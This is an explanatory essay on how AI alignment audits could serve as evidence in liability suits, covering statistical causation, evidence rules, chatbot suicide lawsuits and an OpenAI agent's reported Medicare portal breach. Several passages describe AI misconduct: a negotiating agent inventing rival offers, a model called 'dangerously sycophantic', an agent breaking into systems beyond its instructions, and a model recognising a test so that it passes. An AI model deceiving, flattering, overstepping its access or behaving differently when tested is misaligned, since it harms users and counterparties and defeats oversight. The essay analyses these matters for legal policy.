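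AI systems also allow a kind of proof that was unavailable in *Zuchowicz*. If the developer has kept the agent's weights and the record of the negotiation, an expert can rerun the negotiation a hundred times with the missing safeguard in place. If the agent then almost never gives the false assurance, that is good evidence that the safeguard would have prevented the original one.

Replaying a conversation is less helpful when the injury also happens to people who never used the product. American courts have met this problem with drugs and chemicals. If r₁ is the rate of injury among people exposed to the product and r₀ is the rate among comparable people who were not, then a common estimate of the chance that the product caused one exposed person's injury is

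(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

The estimated probability that a product caused a user's injury exceeds 50% only if the product more than doubles the risk. If 5 in 100,000 chatbot users were injured, compared with 4 in 100,000 similar people who do not use one, the probability would be 20%. An alignment audit measures neither rate, because auditors count a model's bad answers, not injuries among the people who read them.

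### Bare statistics

Even a probability above one half may not be enough to prove a civil claim. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo at which 1,000 people are in the seats but only 499 have paid. The organiser picks one spectator and sues him for the price of a ticket, with no evidence except these numbers. The chance that the spectator sneaked in is 50.1%, which seems to satisfy the civil standard of proof, yet almost everyone thinks the spectator should win. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a driver off the road, and her main evidence against the defendant was that it ran the only licensed bus line on that street. A Massachusetts court held that this was not enough.

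An audit can produce the same puzzle. Suppose the agent cited a rival offer in 40 of its simulated negotiations and invented 24 of those offers. A supplier then sues over a rival offer that the agent cited in a real negotiation. Nobody can check whether that offer existed, because an accident has destroyed the company's files. The audit suggests a 60% chance that the agent invented it.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered an explanation of the rodeo case in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). They call evidence sensitive if it would probably have been different had the accusation been false. A witness who saw the man climb the fence would probably not have said so if the man had paid, but the count of seats and tickets would have been almost exactly the same. They doubt, though, that courts should care about such points of epistemology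 for their own sake, and they give a practical reason based on incentives. If the organiser can win against anyone in the seats, buying a ticket does not protect spectators from being sued, so they have less reason to buy one.

The 60% figure is insensitive in the same way, because the auditors would have reported it even if this particular offer had been real. But the argument from incentives is weaker in the company's case. Unlike a spectator, who cannot change how many other people sneak in, the company can reduce how often its agent invents offers by retraining it or filtering its e-mails. Holding the company liable on the basis of the statistic would give it a reason to do so. Courts may still refuse, because the company would then have to pay for every cited offer, including the 40% that were genuine.

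These doubts do not apply when the supplier uses the rate to show that the company was careless to release the agent. The company decided to release it for all the negotiations at once, so a rate is the right kind of evidence for judging that decision.

Courts have sometimes used statistics to decide who pays damages. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES could not tell which manufacturer had supplied it. California's highest court allowed them to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. Ramakrishnan cites the case as an example of judges relaxing the rules so that a whole class of victims does not go without a remedy. Victims of a cyberattack who cannot identify the AI model behind it might ask courts for a similar exception.

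### Character or similar incidents?

A company would probably also object to the audit under Rule 404 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which forbids using a person's character or other wrongs to prove that he acted in the same way on a particular occasion. For example, a prosecutor may not argue that a man robbed a bank because he is the sort of person who robs banks, but she may use an earlier robbery for another purpose, such as proving that he knew how to open the safe.

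Courts more readily admit evidence of past incidents when it concerns a product. A claimant whose ladder collapsed may usually tell the jury about other collapses of the same model if the circumstances were substantially similar. Many judges require less similarity when the claimant offers the incidents only to show that the manufacturer had notice of a danger. Under these rules, the driver could probably use the two transcripts about licences. She would have more trouble using the 24 invented offers, which a judge might exclude because they would likely make jurors think of the agent as a liar.

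It is unsettled whether courts should treat audit findings about an AI model like evidence of a person's character or like evidence of a product's design. Rule 404 refers to a "person", and a model is not legally a person. Every copy of the agent also has the same weights, just as ladders of the same make share a design. On the other hand, the rule forbids exactly this kind of argument, that the agent lied to the supplier because it is deceptive, and jurors may overrate a model's "character" as readily as a person's. Judges might also treat simulations as experiments instead of incidents. They usually admit an experiment to show how an accident happened only if its conditions were close enough to the real ones.

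Rule 406 may let courts admit some audit findings. It allows evidence of a habit, meaning a regular response to a specific situation, to prove conduct on a particular occasion. An agent that misreads one form of licence in 19 of 20 reruns has something very like a habit, whereas an overall rate of 0.3% does not show a regular response to a specific situation.

### The chatbot injury cases

Courts have had little chance to decide such questions, because the best-known early case ended in a settlement. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbots, and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead, including wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The judge also held that the chatbot was a product,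 which allowed claims about its design. The Associated Press (2026) reported in January that the companies had agreed to settle this case and others in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms, so no jury considered the companies' test results.

Testing is more central to *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the family of a teenager who died by suicide filed in San Francisco in August 2025. The family alleges that OpenAI brought forward the launch of its model GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and overruled staff who wanted more time. Ramakrishnan describes several later complaints that repeat these allegations. Seven suits from November 2025 also allege that OpenAI released the model despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", in the words of Fortune (2025).

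In its answer to the Raine complaint, OpenAI also relied on its tests, saying it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that its published scorecard showed the model had passed. The company disputes causation too, arguing that the boy's misuse of the platform caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*).

A passing score is some evidence of care, but its value depends on whether the test resembled the conversations at issue. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A model could therefore pass a test of short exchanges and still respond unsafely to a user who talks to it for hours. A jury would need the test scenarios and transcripts as well as the scores to decide whether the testing was reasonable.

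In February 2026 a California court ordered the coordination of twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In July lawyers expected the number to reach 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI maintains that it is a service, in which case the stricter law on products would not apply, but the families' negligence claims do not depend on whether it is a product.

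State governments have also begun to use developers' disclosures as evidence. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October cite the company's own admissions about the attack on Hugging Face (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Iowa brought a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

### Questions after the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". An audit could have helped answer only some of the many questions an investigator would have about such an event.

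| Question | What an earlier audit could contribute |
|---|---|
| What did the agent open or copy, and whose data was it? | Nothing; the investigator needs the logs |
| How did it get past the portal's controls? | Methods that the agent had used on similar controls |
| Had anyone told it to do so? | Only how often it exceeded its instructions in tests |
| Did the developer know that it might? | A great deal, if the auditors had given it tasks with locked systems |
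| Would a restriction have stopped it? | A great deal, if they had repeated those tasks with the restriction |
| Why did the government learn of it months later? | Nothing |

An audit can answer only questions about what the developer knew and chose before the event. For this breach, the answers to the first and third questions depend on records that the developer and the portal's operator kept at the time. The last question is about how people at the company behaved. If the direct effects were minor, the delay may well have been a large part of why the incident was unacceptable, and no test of the model would have predicted the delay.

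### The European Union's new product rules

Claimants in Europe will soon have an easier way to obtain audit findings. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, once member states have written it into national law. The directive counts software as a product, so the San Francisco dispute about products and services would matter much less in Europe. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove carelessness.

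A claimant who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

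A developer therefore risks losing the case if it hides an audit, and it gains little by never commissioning one. Manufacturers in most member states have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect when they sold the product. But that defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not on what the company knew, so a developer that skipped a standard test cannot plead ignorance of a fault the test would have revealed.

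The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. The burned driver could claim under it, but the supplier who lost $20,000 could not, because that loss was purely financial and the Directive protects only natural persons.

### Does liability discourage looking?

Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate their own models. Testing can help a company show that it took care, but claimants can also use the results against it. He thinks this is more worrying for AI than for most products, because so much of the expertise needed to understand the risks is inside the companies.

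To illustrate the incentive, suppose a model has a 50% chance of containing a fault, and an unrepaired fault has a 10% chance of causing $20 million of harm. A free test would always find the fault if it exists, and repairing it would cost $1 million. Testing and repairing would therefore cost $0.5 million on average and prevent $1 million of expected harm. Suppose also that victims win 30% of the time if the company never tested. If the company found the fault and left it, they win 80% of the time and punitive damages double the award. The first row of the table gives the company's expected costs under these assumptions, in millions of dollars.

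| Rule | No test | Test, no repair | Test and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Liability for failing to test | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Privilege for audits | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Under ordinary negligence, a company that cares only about money does not test its model. This result depends on the invented 30% chance that the victims win. That chance would rise if courts treated the lack of a test as strong evidence of carelessness, as they often treat a company's failure to follow its industry's standards. At 80%, as in the second row, the company would test the model and repair it.

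English law might make the problem worse. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, thinks that a developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or "insufficiently tested" uses. If that includes uses the developer itself should have tested, skipping the tests could help it avoid liability. The Taskforce also thinks that a company that builds an application is more likely to owe a duty if it has sent out updates to reduce risks, which could discourage such updates.

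Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would not solve the problem. Evidence that a company knew of the danger would still increase punitive damages, and the company would have even more reason to avoid evidence that its model had caused an injury. His example is a developer that publishes its model's weights instead of running the model on its own servers, where it would have logs. Victims of a cyberattack may then be unable to show that the attacker used that model. Under a negligence rule, the developer at least has to worry that a jury will find it careless to publish the weights.

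He suggests that legislatures consider making developers that lose a lawsuit pay extra if they did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or did not hire competent independent auditors. After a catastrophe, directors who failed to hire such auditors could be personally liable. These penalties would move a company towards the second row of the table. But they would apply only when a victim sues and wins, so they would do little about harms that nobody traces to a model.

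A privilege would instead keep audit reports out of court. As the third row shows, the company would lose nothing by testing, but it would have no new reason to fix any problems it found. The driver would also lose her best evidence. Some American states have created privileges for companies' environmental audits, but courts have been reluctant to recognise a general privilege for self-criticism. Hiring the auditors through a law firm does not reliably protect their report either. After hackers stole customer data from Capital One, a federal court in 2020 ordered the bank to hand over a consultant's report on the breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report even if it had not expected a lawsuit.

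The third remedy is a safe harbour, which protects a developer that meets a stated standard. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have given developers a defence to many injury claims if a private body licensed by the state had certified their models. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about the model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act contain no such protection. Texas has enacted a narrower version, in force since January 2026. A company that discovers its own violation through testing can have a defence when the state's attorney general brings a case, but the defence does not affect a private claim for injury.

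A safe harbour would not change the company's decision in the example, because repairing the fault already removes its liability. It would matter more for a model with faults that no test can rule out, because certification would protect the developer from claims over any that remained. The quality of the certificate would then be crucial, because if the certifying body accepted a clean result from a test that the model recognised, the injured person would bear the loss. A presumption of reasonable care would be safer than complete immunity, because a claimant could overturn it by showing that the test was poor or that the developer had withheld results.

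OpenAI published its incident reports while dozens of suits were pending, which suggests that fear of lawsuits does not always stop a developer from disclosing incidents. But it chose what to publish and when, and the states quoted its admissions within weeks, which other developers will have noticed. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully remove the incentive to avoid investigating. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their models before harm occurs, and give independent people the power to check that they have done it properly.
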